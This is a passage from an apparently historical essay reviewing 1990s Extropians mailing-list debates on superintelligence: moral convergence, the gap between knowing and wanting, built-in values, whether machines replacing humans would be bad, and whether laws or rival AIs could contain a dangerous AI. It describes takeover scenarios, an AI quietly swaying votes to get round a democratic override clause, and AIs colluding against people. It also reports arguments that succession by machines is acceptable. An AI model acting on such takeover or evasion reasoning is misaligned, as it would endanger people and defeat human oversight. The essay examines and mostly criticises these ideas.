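An external goal doesn't make a machine kind either. A machine whose only goal is to answer a physics problem might turn the solar system into computers to find the answer. Bostrom's reasoning suggests that an unkind goal would last, because a machine that changed its goal would be less likely to achieve the one it has now. This is a reason to doubt the drift Sandberg described. Evolution changes goals by selecting among many imperfect copies, but a single machine that chooses its own alterations can reject any that would change its goal.

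Bostrom was also suspicious of a popular belief that superintelligences would devote themselves to intellectual or spiritual pursuits without regard to safety, influence or computing power. People do many of these things because they enjoy them, but a machine that could attach pleasure to any activity might as well attach it to something useful. He warned against "uncritically assuming" that the laws of human motivation would carry over. His argument counts against Forste's appeal to the brightest people, whose many interests may reflect a dislike of monotony that a machine could remove from itself.

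At the end of the post, Bostrom considered what would happen as minds became able to choose their desires. A smoker who wishes she didn't want cigarettes has a second-order desire, meaning a desire about her desires. Today she often smokes anyway. With a technology that reliably changed desires, she could remove the craving, so predicting her behaviour would require knowing what she wants to want. Bostrom concluded that the long-term future would depend mostly on physical limits and on the higher-order desires of whoever had the most power when such technologies arrived. Moral truth plays no part in his forecast. If he was right, the values of the first powerful minds matter a great deal, because if those values aren't good to begin with, nothing will later make them good.

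### Moral truth as a guide for machines

The fullest discussion of the opposite view came in December 1998, in a thread called "Singularity: Individual, Borg, Death?", which grew out of a dispute over loyalty. Yudkowsky had written that his allegiance was "to the Singularity first, humanity second". He wanted to do the right thing and thought intelligence settled what was right, so he felt obliged to create a higher intelligence and obey it. On 2 December Paul Hughes (1998) replied that if he had to choose between logic and survival, he would choose survival every time.

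Yudkowsky (1998) explained the same day why he expected such orders to be right. He wrote that our goals "have objectively real analogues", much as the things we see usually correspond to physical objects. He compared choosing a wrong goal to having a hallucination, or to believing that the sun and the moon are the same size. On this view, a smarter mind should make fewer mistakes about what to want, just as it makes fewer mistakes about astronomy.

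The moral convergence he expected needs three premises:

1. Moral questions have unique answers that don't depend on anyone's opinion.
2. A sufficiently intelligent mind can find those answers, even if people can't.
3. A mind that has found them will act on them.

Yudkowsky had offered something like a wager for the first premise. If it was false, he could do whatever he wanted, and there would be no true reason why he was wrong. He wanted to behave as if it were true, so his behaviour was rational whatever the odds. Another member, Alejandro Dubrovsky, objected that the answers might vary between observers and still put a person in the wrong. On 4 December Yudkowsky (1998) accepted this and proposed to say "opinion-independent" instead.

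Two days later, Fabulich (1998) objected more broadly that choices don't all become equal if there is no single moral truth. He argued that people's existing aims still give them a direction, and that many people find their lives meaningful without anything more.

The wager is also at most a guide to how Yudkowsky should behave, and it gives no evidence about how a machine will behave. If there is no moral truth, minds have nothing to converge on, and an SI will pursue whatever it happens to want. People are in most danger in this case. The wager excludes it on the ground that nothing would matter, though what happened would presumably still matter to the people in danger.

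Yudkowsky admitted that he had little basis for his view. Hal Finney, a programmer on the list, observed that if a moral system is a procedure for ranking possible actions, there are probably infinitely many such systems. He asked how anyone could single out the absolute one, and whether it existed. Yudkowsky answered that the only honest reply was "I don't know". He could see no good reason why objective morality, or even objective reality, should exist, but he hoped that both did. The same day he put the probability that the Singularity was a good thing at 98 per cent, but he was assuming that meaning and reality exist. Without that assumption, the figure is not much of a guide to what to expect.

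The second premise, that a superintelligence could find the answers, was no better supported. Yudkowsky had written, in a passage Fabulich quoted, that people have no moral perceptions and no way to test the value of a choice by experiment. He thought human minds probably couldn't find the answers, and proposed to go beyond them. But intelligence made people better at astronomy because they could check their theories against observations, and it's not obvious what a smarter mind would check its moral theories against. Fabulich's own objection was that a superintelligence would have to judge any new moral idea by the standards it already had. He borrowed a point from Douglas Hofstadter, the author of *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, that rules for breaking rules are still rules.

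People do come to reject moral views they grew up with, so a mind's starting standards don't completely determine its later ones. But two minds that start with different standards can both reason well and still reach different conclusions. Hughes (1998) made a similar point less precisely, doubting on 3 December that speed and complexity would necessarily bring wisdom. On 6 December he gave the example of the Borg, the cyborg collective in *Star Trek* that forcibly absorbs other species, as a more advanced civilisation whose ethics might completely contradict his own. The Borg are fictional, so the example shows that people can easily imagine such a civilisation, but not that one would exist.

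### Knowing what is right and wanting to do it

Bostrom joined the thread on 4 December to dispute Yudkowsky's claim that nobody knew what the objective morality was. He answered that probably everyone on the list knew it was wrong to torture innocent people for a small amount of fun. He argued that if people already know some moral truths, they might also know that it would be better for those now alive to survive the Singularity, and they should plan accordingly. Yudkowsky wouldn't grant even the torture example. He put the probability that such torture is "not right" at 90 per cent or more, and added that he would cheerfully shoot the torturer.

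Yudkowsky then argued that planning of this kind was unnecessary. If it really was right for people to survive, the same reasoning would bind the "Post-Singularity Entities", and if the reasoning was mistaken, it wouldn't. He added that "we have a REAL problem" if morality doesn't bind them at all, but he saw no way of finding out short of trying it. That third possibility is the important one, because a superintelligence could correctly conclude that people ought to survive and still not care. People may also get only one chance to try it.

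Bostrom took the third possibility seriously. His reply survives in Yudkowsky's (1998) answer of 6 December, which quotes it at length. Bostrom was "not at all certain that being superintelligent implies being moral". Some very intelligent people are also very wicked, and he didn't see why this should become impossible beyond some threshold of intelligence. He was willing to suppose that a sufficiently intelligent mind could recognise good and bad, but thought that whether it acted on this would depend on how much weight it gave to morality. He concluded that people should build strong moral drives into superintelligences, linked to a morality that placed great value on human survival.

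The wicked geniuses are only modest evidence. They are all human, with inherited jealousies and appetites that a machine might lack, and the range of human intelligence is small compared with the range the list was discussing. The distinction between knowing and wanting is a much stronger argument. It puts the burden of proof on anyone who thinks moral knowledge moves every mind, and it doesn't depend on whether objective moral truths exist. If they don't, nothing draws minds toward the same values, and if they do, a mind can know them and still act otherwise. Bostrom (1998) made clear on 11 December that he wasn't claiming there were any, and thought "wrong" was simply the English word for acts such as torture for fun.

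Yudkowsky called his philosophy Externalism because it placed morality outside anyone's opinions. Confusingly, moral philosophers use "externalism about motivation" for Bostrom's side of the argument, the view that a person can sincerely judge an act wrong and feel no motivation to avoid it.

Yudkowsky expected knowledge to motivate a machine, apparently because he didn't regard goals as a separate kind of thing. In January 1999 he wrote that "questions of right and wrong are questions of true and false". A month later he called goals "*entirely unnecessary*" and said this was why his superintelligences paid little attention to the ones they started with. But a mind with no goals has no reason to look for moral truth or act on it. Yudkowsky had supplied the missing motive in his reply to Bostrom, where he wrote, "We should program the AI to seek out *correct* answers". So he also needed designers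 to choose what the machine would want, and he disagreed with Bostrom about what they should choose. Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) and Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* both later started from the designers' choice. Bostrom wrote that a superintelligence might surpass people in moral thinking but that its designers would specify its original motivations.

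### Which values to build in

Yudkowsky's objections to Bostrom's plan are better than his case for convergence when the question is what designers should choose. In his reply of 6 December he asked what would happen if people got the values wrong, or if two of the values conflicted. He also challenged Bostrom to define "human". If the definition was too rigid, a machine devoted to human survival might keep people alive for ever while forbidding them to upload or even to relieve their boredom. He called this a hell, and said he would prefer a quick death. He argued that early mistakes would either cancel out or build on one another, and he had no idea where a machine would end up if they built on one another.

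On 7 December, Bostrom (1998) answered the question of what happens if we get it wrong: "Then possibly we're fucked." But he thought the risk was slim and that people could reduce it. In his view, a superintelligence could work out what moral system people had in mind and how they meant it to apply in particular cases, so it wouldn't misread "human". People therefore had to define a moral system that valued their survival and their gradual change into posthumans, and give the machine a strong desire to live by it. As a safeguard, they could add a clause that let humans or their descendants overrule the other laws by democratic decision.

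Bostrom's own distinction between knowing and wanting is a problem for this answer. The machine may understand what people meant by "human" and still want to apply the definition they wrote down. His answer works only if designers can make it want what they meant, which is probably the hardest part of the plan. The democratic clause has a weakness that Bostrom himself described in 1996, when he imagined a machine that shifted people's attitudes without their noticing. A machine with slightly wrong values might obey the clause while influencing people to vote the way it preferred.

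Others doubted that built-in values could last. Billy Brown argued that no group of humans could impose durable artificial constraints on a complex, self-modifying machine, and Yudkowsky (1998) congratulated him on being sane. John Clark thought that hardwiring an AI's actions would only make insanity more likely, and that nobody can outsmart a vastly more intelligent mind. Bostrom told Clark on 8 December that people should avoid coercion and choose values that left the machines with no wish to harm people. He compared this to a society without would-be criminals, which has no use for police. This answers Clark well, and the 1997 post supports it, because a machine has no motive to escape its own ultimate goal.

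In his reply to Brown, however, Yudkowsky questioned whether the goals designers program would be the machine's real ones, a problem that Bostrom's answer doesn't solve. A machine might act on chains of prediction that never pass through the part of it labelled "goals", and end up with implicit goals that nobody wrote. The stability that Bostrom described would protect whatever goals the machine actually has, including accidental ones.

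On 6 December a member who signed as Zenarchy (1998) wrote that a superintelligence could not start a war on religious, political, romantic or territorial grounds, because these things appeal to far less intelligent brains. He suggested that people could give it a morality by feeding it all the world's laws and letting it take the average. He was obviously joking in places, and offered the resulting ethos free with every Big Mac. His claim about war may be right for religion and romance, but territory provides matter and energy, which an intelligent machine would have good reason to want. The world's laws wouldn't help much, because lawmakers wrote them for people and have never needed to forbid acts beyond human ability, such as dismantling the sun.

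Yudkowsky (1998) rejected this sort of optimism the next day, in a reply to another of Zenarchy's posts. He recalled that he had once predicted that the Powers would be ethical, and had been happy until he admitted to himself that he had no idea what "ethical" meant. He had really predicted that there would be titanic beings with a purpose he couldn't foresee and no reason not to flatten anything in their way, and that this would be good in a sense people would accept if they were intelligent enough. On that view, a superintelligence could be perfectly moral and still do everything Clemmensen had warned about.

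## Would it be bad if machines replaced people?

By the end of 1998 Yudkowsky no longer promised that superintelligences would spare people, only that whatever they did would be good. Since the first warnings in the archive, some members had similarly accepted that machines might displace humanity and denied that this would be a disaster. Someone who believes this can accept every step of Clemmensen's side-effect argument without minding the outcome. Showing him that the machines would be dangerous wouldn't change his mind, so a critic has to explain what the world would lose if they replaced people.

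On 25 August 1996, Musick wrote that it would probably be a good thing if machines replaced people. His reason was "Survival of the fittest", and he added that people are all for it when they are the fittest. Voss answered that his life was much more important to him than the theory of evolution, and that he valued AI only to the extent that it expanded his life and the lives of people dear to him. Musick had a point about the double standard, but his reason is a poor one. In biology, the fittest are those that leave the most surviving offspring, so by his reasoning it would also be good if a germ killed every human being and lived on in rats.

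### Genes, memes or me

Stephen de Vries, who wrote from a South African university, defended succession more fully. He could "definitely see ourselves creating our evolutionary successors", and he thought the universal law was simply to exist or not to exist. On 26 August Sandberg replied that the important question was what kind of existence. Besides the separate niches he had proposed, he imagined a symbiosis in which people became parts of larger living and artificial organisms. People might contribute optimism, pattern recognition and "the ability to scratch well". In the long run they might become permanent parts of these organisms, as free-living bacteria once became parts of animal and plant cells. That comparison is only partly reassuring, because the descendants of those bacteria are everywhere but can no longer live on their own.

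De Vries also asked Voss to imagine that he had invented an algorithm crucial to a very successful artificial life form that was about to replace humanity. One of Voss's ideas would then be immortal and would start a new era in evolution. De Vries asked whether Voss wanted to live on through his genes or through his memes, meaning the ideas he passed on to other minds.

More answered first, with "NEITHER!" He would settle for his genes living on if he had to, and he hoped that those of his ideas that survived critical testing would live on, but he was far more interested in living on himself. He delighted in advanced technology and had no interest in self-sacrifice, so he cared what values AI researchers built into their machines. Voss was content to leave the reply to More, who he said had written "The Book" on identity. More's doctoral dissertation was about personal identity.

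A member named Sean Hastings asked More whether he was a closet dualist, someone who believes that the mind is separate from the body. If not, Hastings asked, what could this "me" be except a label for a certain set of information? On 28 August More denied being a dualist. He wrote that his ideas and values might all continue in other people, but if a thousand people each absorbed a few of them and combined them in new ways, he would not have survived. He would survive only if enough of the elements of his personality continued together. He said "enough" because he thought identity was a matter of degree.

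This is a good answer to de Vries's question. An inventor does not survive just because his algorithm runs in every machine on earth. But More's view of identity is a problem for his own hope of becoming something far beyond human. If survival is a matter of degree, each improvement might leave a little less of him, and after enough of them the result might be no closer to the More of 1996 than a machine somebody else built.

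On 27 August, de Vries (1996) raised a version of this difficulty in *AI at all costs*. (The archive dates this post to 2002, but Voss answered it the same day in 1996, so the clock on de Vries's computer was probably wrong.) He divided people who wanted immortality into two groups. Some wanted to live on through their current minds or bodies, and others didn't care what became of the "I" as long as their descendants were better. De Vries put himself in the second group. He was loyal to complexity and "neg-entropy", the opposite of disorder. He said that self-sacrifice was never an option, but neither was standing in the way of a superior intelligence. He reconciled these with what he called amateur metaphysics, in which the only thing that was essentially him was the "life force" in everything alive. On this view, making way for better machines isn't self-sacrifice, because life carries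 on.

Voss objected that the people in de Vries's first group didn't want to live on only through their current minds and bodies. They wanted to transform and add to them step by step, so as to keep their identity, and to choose which parts to retain. He also argued that de Vries confused *having* a life force with *being* one. Other creatures have it too, he said, so it can't be what makes de Vries himself. He considered anyone who truly believed that a person could be sacrificed to the life force extremely dangerous. He saw the same pattern in sacrifice to God, race, country or progress, and called it "Scary".

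Voss was right about identity, but de Vries's position didn't depend on it. De Vries could have said that he would die, that this was a pity for him, and that the arrival of something better mattered more. Many people think this way about causes they would die for, and Voss's argument about the word "I" doesn't refute them. Voss's remark about danger is a stronger objection, because a person may give up his own life for a cause, but the machines in de Vries's question were going to replace everyone, including people who had never heard of the cause.

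Tim Robbins, another member, wrote to de Vries that the point of immortality was continuity of the self. He wanted a better self, not just better descendants, and this required some limit on how far he let himself change. On 2 September de Vries replied that anyone who greatly increased the size and speed of his mind would be unlikely to keep the same values and would definitely not keep the same identity. He argued that only the growth stays constant in someone who grows continuously, so "I" must be a process and not a thing.

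I think de Vries seriously weakened the assumption that a person can change without limit and still survive. But his conclusion doesn't follow.

A tree also grows continuously, and so does a rival's mind, so growth alone can't define a particular self. Most people at fifty have little in common with the child they were at five but still count that child's life as their own, perhaps because each year led to the next. A machine that someone else builds from scratch has no such link to anyone.

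Musick had become more worried by 19 November, when he relied on the same link and wrote that technology was as much a part of people as the cells of their bodies. He saw transformation into something more glorious where some saw humanity's extinction, and asked, "Does the butterfly destroy the caterpillar?" A caterpillar does become a butterfly, but two days earlier Musick had predicted that advanced beings would take apart the people who failed to transform themselves. The comparison doesn't fit those people, who would be destroyed without being transformed.

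### If killing everyone were right

Bostrom raised a harder case on 4 September 1996. He listed three ways the first >AI might turn out bad: by accident, because a bad group had built it, or through moral convergence. In the last case, sufficiently intelligent beings would see that annihilating humans was for the best. Bostrom added in brackets, "In this case we should perhaps let it happen?"

This is more cautious than de Vries's view. Bostrom didn't say that machines would be better than people, and he hedged with a "perhaps" and a question mark. But he listed the case among the ways an AI could be *bad*, which doesn't quite fit. If the killing really were for the best, the machine would be doing the right thing, and the only objection left would be that its victims wanted to live.

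Two years later he gave that objection a good deal of weight. Yudkowsky had told him that it would be immoral to make sure superintelligences were kind to people and let them upload, "Every bit as immoral as torturing little children to death", and that the evil was more certain than in the case of torture. It's hard to see why Yudkowsky was so certain, since he had just told the list that he didn't know whether objective morality existed.

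On 7 December Bostrom (1998) offered to disagree, and then argued that people should place a premium on human survival even if Yudkowsky was partly right:

1. People want to survive. Even if the premium were slightly immoral, it would be asking too much of them to engineer their own martyrdom in cold blood, and he "would not vote for that policy".
2. The universe has room. A few humans who refused to upload might waste resources, but there are enough resources to afford them.
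3. Sparing people is a moral insurance policy. If human life turned out to have great value after all, letting a selfish superintelligence destroy it would be hundreds of times worse than what Hitler did.

The appeal to what people want is a weak moral argument, since people want many things they shouldn't have. But Bostrom applied it only to a *slight* wrong, where it seems reasonable, because few moral codes demand that people die to avoid a small waste. The other two points support each other. Insurance makes sense when it takes few resources and the possible loss is enormous, and the universe is so large that this insurance would take only a small share of its resources. The argument also works for someone like Yudkowsky, who cared only about doing right and admitted that he didn't know what that was.

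Den Otter, another member, gave a further reason for this insurance in August 1999. He pointed out that Powers could kill everyone on earth and discover five minutes later that they had been wrong. A superintelligence could reverse a mistaken decision to spare people, but not a mistaken decision to kill them. This argument works only if later, wiser minds can revise the extra weight given to human survival. Yudkowsky's fear that a badly worded rule would keep people alive in misery for ever was about a rule that nobody could revise.

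Bostrom first wondered whether people should accept a moral conclusion that went against them, and later said they should override it if their annihilation would be only slightly better than their survival. The two remarks are compatible, because he never said what people should do if annihilation would be overwhelmingly better.

Yudkowsky had asked den Otter whether he was absolutely certain that morality was subjective. In *Re: Yudkowsky's AI (again)*, den Otter (1999) replied on 25 March 1999, "Probably, but who cares?" He argued that seeking to live and prosper was always a good decision, if only because it gave him time to consider such philosophical questions. He said that if "objective morality" told him to die, it could "go and kiss my ass".

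The remark about buying time is better than it looks, because it applies the insurance argument to one person. A man who stays alive can still change his mind about whether he should have. But his survival may harm others in the meantime, so "always" is far too strong. He was also telling Yudkowsky that he could learn the moral truth and decline to act on it. Perhaps without intending to, he was showing how a superintelligence could do the same, as Bostrom had warned it might. A machine with den Otter's attitude could give the same reply if objective morality required it to spare him.

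### What the two sides valued

The dispute went on through the summer of 1999, and Yudkowsky and den Otter turned out to disagree about what it means to want something. Den Otter held that everyone pursues goals for the pleasure of achieving them, whether they admit it or not. Since the dead feel no pleasure, he argued, anyone who builds a machine that kills him has cheated himself. He told Yudkowsky that the AI's existence mattered only in relation to Yudkowsky, and would lose its meaning if Yudkowsky ceased to exist.

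Yudkowsky answered that his goal was "not 'seeing X' but simply 'X'". He wouldn't be there to see what the machines accomplished, but his goal didn't require it. He was right that people can care about a world without them, and so can sincerely welcome successors. A mother who buys life insurance may get some satisfaction from it, but she wants her children to have the money, and they will get it only when she dies.

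He was less convincing about why everyone should. On 28 July Yudkowsky called selfishness insane, because it treats one person as special without a rational reason and so violates Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest explanation. But Occam's razor is for choosing between beliefs about what exists. Den Otter's wish to go on living isn't such a belief, so the razor doesn't apply to it.

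Even if Yudkowsky was right that nobody is special, this doesn't favour replacement. An impartial judge must give den Otter's life the same weight as anyone else's, and likewise the lives of the other six billion people alive in 1999, most of whom wanted to live. To conclude that their deaths wouldn't matter, the judge needs another premise, for example that the machines' lives would be worth much more, or that sparing people would greatly hinder the machines. Bostrom had already given a reason to doubt the latter.

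Yudkowsky didn't claim that replacement would be good. When den Otter said that humanity was a sinking ship and that Yudkowsky was punching holes in it, Yudkowsky rather liked the metaphor. He agreed that humanity would sink, and wrote that the thing to do was to punch the holes and "hope we can breathe water". On 1 August he explained that he didn't care whether AIs replaced people or uploaded them, because it wasn't his job to care. That was up to the first superintelligences, who would know more than he did. He served "an unspecified that-which-is-right", and would move against anyone who advocated human extinction just as he would against anyone who advocated survival at all costs. According to Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026), he has since radically changed his mind about AI.

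De Vries, by contrast, did specify what he valued, which was complexity. He did not require that his successors enjoy anything or care about anyone. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom described futures in which unguided evolution keeps producing complex and intelligent forms of organisation while it gradually eliminates every kind of being that people care about. Valuing complexity would give De Vries no reason to regret such a future, but most people would regret it, probably including many who find the word "successors" appealing.

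In November 1999 Hanson posted the opening of a short story by the novelist Bruce Sterling, published in *Nature*, in which an anthropologist in the year 2380 announces that there are no human beings left and calls it a personal setback. Hal Finney (1999), in *Re: Posthumans in Nature*, found this refreshing. The anthropologist was presumably posthuman, yet cared about extinct species just as people do. Finney concluded that people shouldn't mind so much whether their descendants carry on their genes, provided that they carry on their culture. He complained that even list members fell into a form of "chauvinism" by siding with the humans whenever they imagined a war between humans and machines, without asking which group was morally more deserving.

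This is the most attractive case for succession in the archive, and it's right that belonging to a species is a poor reason to deserve anything. But it depends on the machines being like Sterling's anthropologist, and neither Clemmensen nor Musick suggested in their warnings that they would be. A neutron star full of computers might not have inherited anyone's culture. The warnings also described a case in which Finney's question about the imagined war is fairly easy to answer. If machines kill people for their matter, and the people have done nothing to them, the people are in the right, however impressive the machines are.

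### Why immortalists had little use for successors

People who expect to die within a few decades already accept that others will replace them, and many take comfort in it. For them, de Vries's proposal changes who their heirs will be, but Extropians hoped not to need heirs. More told the Ottawa Citizen (1995) that they had to look after the environment because they planned on living a long time: "It's not our children and grandchildren Extropians are worried about. It's ourselves." Someone who hopes to live for thousands of years has far more to lose from being replaced than someone who hopes to live for eighty, and takes little comfort in the thought that the young will carry on.

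That probably explains why admiration for Moravec's books didn't turn into agreement with him. On 28 July 1999 More wrote that, unlike Moravec and perhaps Yudkowsky, he had no interest in being superseded by something better: "I want to *become* something better." A few days later den Otter described seeing Moravec on a television programme about robots, where he seemed to sincerely believe that it was right for AIs to replace people and was comforted by the thought that they would remember people as their parents. Den Otter did not care at all about offspring, artificial or biological, and wanted to experience the future himself.

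Yet the movement's ideas also made succession hard to dismiss. Extropians regarded humanity as a transitional stage on the way to something greater, and they measured progress by intelligence and growth, which a machine might have in larger amounts than any person. Most of them stopped short of de Vries's conclusion because they wanted to survive, but that objection covers only the person who makes it. Den Otter told Yudkowsky that when a man dies, the universe might as well cease to exist as far as that man is concerned. By that reasoning, den Otter had no reason to object to machines killing everyone the day after his own death. Bostrom's premium on human survival protects those people too, including the ones who never wanted to live for ever.

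## Would laws, trade and rival machines hold a dangerous AI in check?

Bostrom gave human survival extra weight, but that protects people only if the machines do too. Hanson thought people on the list worried too much about what machines would value. He expected the arrangements that already stop people from killing one another to work on machines as well.

On 26 August 1996, Hanson replied to More's warning that superintelligences in the computer networks might extort people. He pointed out that the United States is not usually at war with Mexico and that tall people have not slaughtered short people, and he thought affection had little to do with either. He said that armies deter nations, laws deter criminals, and "we all need each other in various ways". He concluded that people had little to fear from AIs that were not enslaved and that took part in the same institutions as humans, owning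 property and siding with different nations and corporations.

The next day somebody, apparently Bostrom, asked Hanson whether he meant that society shapes the values of the agents in it. Hanson said he meant instead that legal and military deterrence prevents violence among agents with all sorts of values. His position is attractive because deterrence might restrain a machine whose values had come out wrong. Voss wanted a breakthrough in ethics before AI outsmarted people, but nobody knew how to get one.

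Hanson's argument applies to Clemmensen's indifferent machine as well as to a malicious one, as long as the harm comes a little at a time and leaves somebody able to sue. A factory owner who doesn't care whether his smoke kills the neighbours will still fit a filter if he expects them to sue.

His examples are weaker than the argument, and neither is much like the gap between people and a superintelligence. By 1848 the United States had taken about half of Mexico's territory, and the Mexican army could not stop an American invasion today. The peace probably owes more to trade, to the difficulty of ruling a hostile country, and to the fact that many Americans would be appalled, which is a matter of values. Tall people have only a slight advantage over short ones, and their parents, bosses and police officers may be short.

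Hanson ended by warning that people did have something to fear from AIs that could do their jobs better and for less. He had a similar view of uploads. In his essay *If Uploads Come First*, he expected cheap copying of minds to push wages down while total wealth rose, and he thought people would do better to accept uploads, or at worst tax them, than to delay or segregate them. But the warning about jobs undermines part of his case for calm. If machines can do every job better and for less, people will depend on machines that no longer need them, and only law and force will be left to hold the machines in check.

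### Hunting down a bad machine

On 30 August Bostrom bluntly summarized Hanson's view as he understood it, which was that a somewhat malicious >AI would not harm humans because it was illegal and "The police would come and get it." He said he feared he had misunderstood, but Hanson replied that he had not. In the worst case, Hanson said, people would hunt the machine down and kill it, and if that didn't deter it enough, they might kill all its kin, which he called "An ancient idea".

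The threat to kin has worked among people because relatives who expect to share the punishment have a reason to restrain a family member who might commit a crime. It could work among AIs that want to survive and can watch one another. But kinship is an odd notion for software. A program with a thousand identical copies might not mind losing most of them, and the police would have to find them all. The threat also fits badly with Hanson's first post, in which AIs behave because they have property and allies to lose. An honest AI that expects to die for a relative's crime has less reason to trust the law, and might decide it is safer to help the relative.

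On 3 September Bostrom accepted that people could deal with a moderate >AI, but not with one a million times faster than a human brain, which might manipulate society without anyone noticing. Police can't arrest anyone for a crime they haven't noticed, and even if they did notice, the machine's speed would still give it an advantage. During a twelve-hour overnight break in the investigation, it would have nearly fourteen hundred years, by its own clock, to prepare.

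Hanson conceded in less than four hours that if there were one mean super-AI and the rest of the world was far behind, "we would be at its mercy". He said the same of one person in sole control of nanotechnology, nuclear weapons or "homemade black holes". But he thought that, realistically, no AI would be too far ahead of the others, "so they can police each other".

This was a bigger concession than it may seem, because in August the argument had relied on human police and armies to keep the machines in order, and by September it relied on some machines to restrain others. That works only if the machines are close enough in ability and at least one strong machine has a reason to object when another harms people. Hanson asserted the first condition and didn't mention the second.

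### How big a lead?

Bostrom replied on the morning of 4 September. He first disputed the claim that no AI would be far ahead. If breakthroughs in computer technology remained, he argued, an AI might reach them first by augmenting itself, a view he credited to Clemmensen. It might also be the first to use nanotechnology efficiently. If nanotechnology was as powerful as Eric Drexler thought (his *Engines of Creation* had made the idea famous in 1986), access to one laboratory would be enough, and the contest would be "over before anyone except the AI had realised it had begun".

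A simple calculation shows what Bostrom and Hanson disagreed about. Suppose two laboratories follow exactly the same path, one six months behind the other. If the ability of their machines doubles every two years, the leader's machine is about a fifth better, and the two can monitor each other. If it doubles every week, the leader is 26 doublings ahead, and its machine is about 67 million times better. Rivals could therefore be close behind in time, as Hanson thought, and still be hopelessly behind in ability, as Bostrom thought.

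Neither Hanson nor Bostrom had evidence about the rate. Bostrom's reply was heavily conditional, but he only needed to show that Hanson's reassurance depended on something nobody knew, and he did. The disagreement lasted, and it is the main subject of *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013).

Sandberg expected a succession of better and better minds, which was a stronger reason than Hanson had given for expecting small gaps. In the passage Clemmensen quoted on 10 September, Sandberg made fun of the standard story, in which a workstation at MIT transcends during the night and takes over the world. He pointed out that the lesser minds would still be around when a superintelligence arrived, so it would not be "a single giant among lilliputs". It would have to deal with many human-sized beings and whole armies of dog-sized ones.

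Clemmensen called this plausible but thought his own scenario more likely. He still expected the first SI to be a person and a computer working together. An experimenter trying to produce an SI would use each gain to get the next one, so a long series of gradually improving AIs need not come first. This is a weak answer, because many people had workstations in 1996, and if one experimenter could do this, others would presumably not be far behind. His SI would also include a human brain, which would slow the SI down until the computer could do without the brain.

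Sandberg's crowd of lesser minds would be some protection, but how much would depend on whether they acted before the AI could resist.

In mid-1999 Yudkowsky raised a different problem with Hanson's picture of AIs allied with different nations and corporations. He wrote that a superhuman intelligence created by one side in a conflict would "very rapidly become its own side". He also thought that a free society with nanotechnology could not be stable, and would not last long enough for legal questions to matter, because any research laboratory could produce either a military weapon that destroyed everything or a computer with far more than human ability. His remark about sides depends on his belief that intelligence brings its own goals, which he never established. But even without that belief, an alliance with a much more capable partner is risky, since the partner can leave when it no longer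 gains anything.

### Which bad machines would other machines stop?

Bostrom then supposed that Hanson was right and progress would be slower. The first AI would then not be alone, because its discoveries would spread and people would use them to build others. He doubted that the others would protect anyone, since they would in effect be its offspring and could inherit its basic properties, even its values. A bad first AI might influence the design of later computers until they shared a tacit consensus about "finally getting rid of the human pest".

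Machines that inherit the same values may still come into conflict, depending on what those values are. If they all want the solar system to become one vast computer, they can work together on it, but if each wants to own the solar system, they will fight over it. Bostrom's worry applies only if the machines inherit the first kind of value, a wish about how the world should be.

Bostrom gave three causes of a bad first AI: an accident, a bad group of builders, and moral convergence. He claimed that the last two would defeat policing even if progress was slow and the first AI had little influence on other AIs.

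He was right to leave accidents out of that claim. If several laboratories work independently and one of them makes a mistake, the other machines don't have the mistake and may well notice it. Hanson's argument is strongest here. But people working independently can make the same mistake. In 1996 companies worldwide were discovering that their programmers had stored years as two digits, so the year 2000 would look like 1900. Nobody had planned this. Memory was expensive, and the short form was the convention. Machines built by similar methods might share a flaw in the same way, and none of them would be able to notice it.

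Bostrom's argument about bad builders is roughly that any group that builds the first >AI, for military or commercial purposes, must already be powerful and will become more so by succeeding. The values of that company, state or culture will therefore "not unlikely" go into later AIs too. This seems overstated. The United States was the strongest country in the world when it built the first atomic bomb, yet four years later the Soviet Union, with quite different values, had one too. If several groups build AIs, a bad group's machine might have to contend with good ones, or at least ones hostile to it. Mutual policing would then resemble the Cold War, which restrained both sides but was not safe. Bostrom's claim holds only if one group keeps its lead long enough to decide what the later machines are like, which is close to the case Hanson had conceded.

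There is also a limit to how bad the second case would be for humanity, because the bad group consists of people, and people who want power usually want somebody to have power over.

Moral convergence would defeat policing completely, because every machine would approve of what the dangerous one did. It is also the least likely of the three, for reasons Bostrom gave in 1998, when he doubted that superintelligence implied morality. But policing would also fail if the other machines simply didn't think people were worth a fight. Bostrom's list doesn't include this case, because he was asking what would make the first AI bad. Indifference is a much easier condition to meet than moral convergence, and it is probably the most serious problem with Hanson's reply. Rivals have good reasons to stop one another from taking things they want for themselves, but no such reason to protect the people who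 have those things now.

Property law might give an AI a reason not to rob people. In most countries the strong don't rob the old and frail of their savings, partly because the same rules protect everyone's savings. An AI with property might hesitate to set a precedent that others could use against it. This is probably the best form of Hanson's argument, though he didn't spell it out in these posts. But owners can agree to respect one another's property and nobody else's. At a conference in Berlin in 1884 and 1885, the European powers agreed on rules for claiming territory in Africa, and no African ruler took part. The powers were close rivals and policed one another quite well for years afterwards, but this did not protect the people who lived there.

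### Forste's argument from Hayek

None of this policing would be necessary if machines had a lasting use for people. Clemmensen hoped that an SI would develop a morality that included preserving humanity. Replying on 3 September, Forste drew on Friedrich Hayek, an economist many libertarians admired, for a reason to preserve humanity that did not depend on morality.

Hayek argued that nobody can successfully plan a whole economy, because the knowledge it runs on is scattered among millions of people who could never report all of it. A farmer knows which corner of his field floods, and a machinist knows which press sticks. Prices let other people respond to such facts without learning them. If the press sticks often enough, the parts become dearer and buyers go elsewhere, and nobody in the head office of the economy has to hear about the press. Forste recommended *The Constitution of Liberty*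 and the three volumes of *Law, Legislation, and Liberty*, which he said were also books about computation and epistemology. He applied them to an SI as follows:

1. An SI as such can only compute. If it wants to do anything else, it needs senses and limbs.
2. Building these would waste time and resources, since five billion people already have them, attached to excellent computers.
3. It also needs to know about resources that might be useful to it. Much of this knowledge is in people's heads, and the only effective ways of getting at all of it are to trade with people or possibly to "uplift" everyone, raising them to a higher level of ability.
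4. An SI therefore does better by cooperating with people than by working everything out from first principles.

Forste wanted the SI to uplift only those who consented, starting with the transhumanists, and to trade with everybody else. He also proposed that anyone seriously worried should work out how an SI would refute Hayek, and find the flaws in Hayek's arguments before building one. This was one of the more practical suggestions in the thread, because people could start on it at once.

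The first step of Forste's argument is flawed. He wrote that an SI that only wanted to sit and compute would present no threat, but Clemmensen's SI wanted little else and took apart the solar system to get the hardware.

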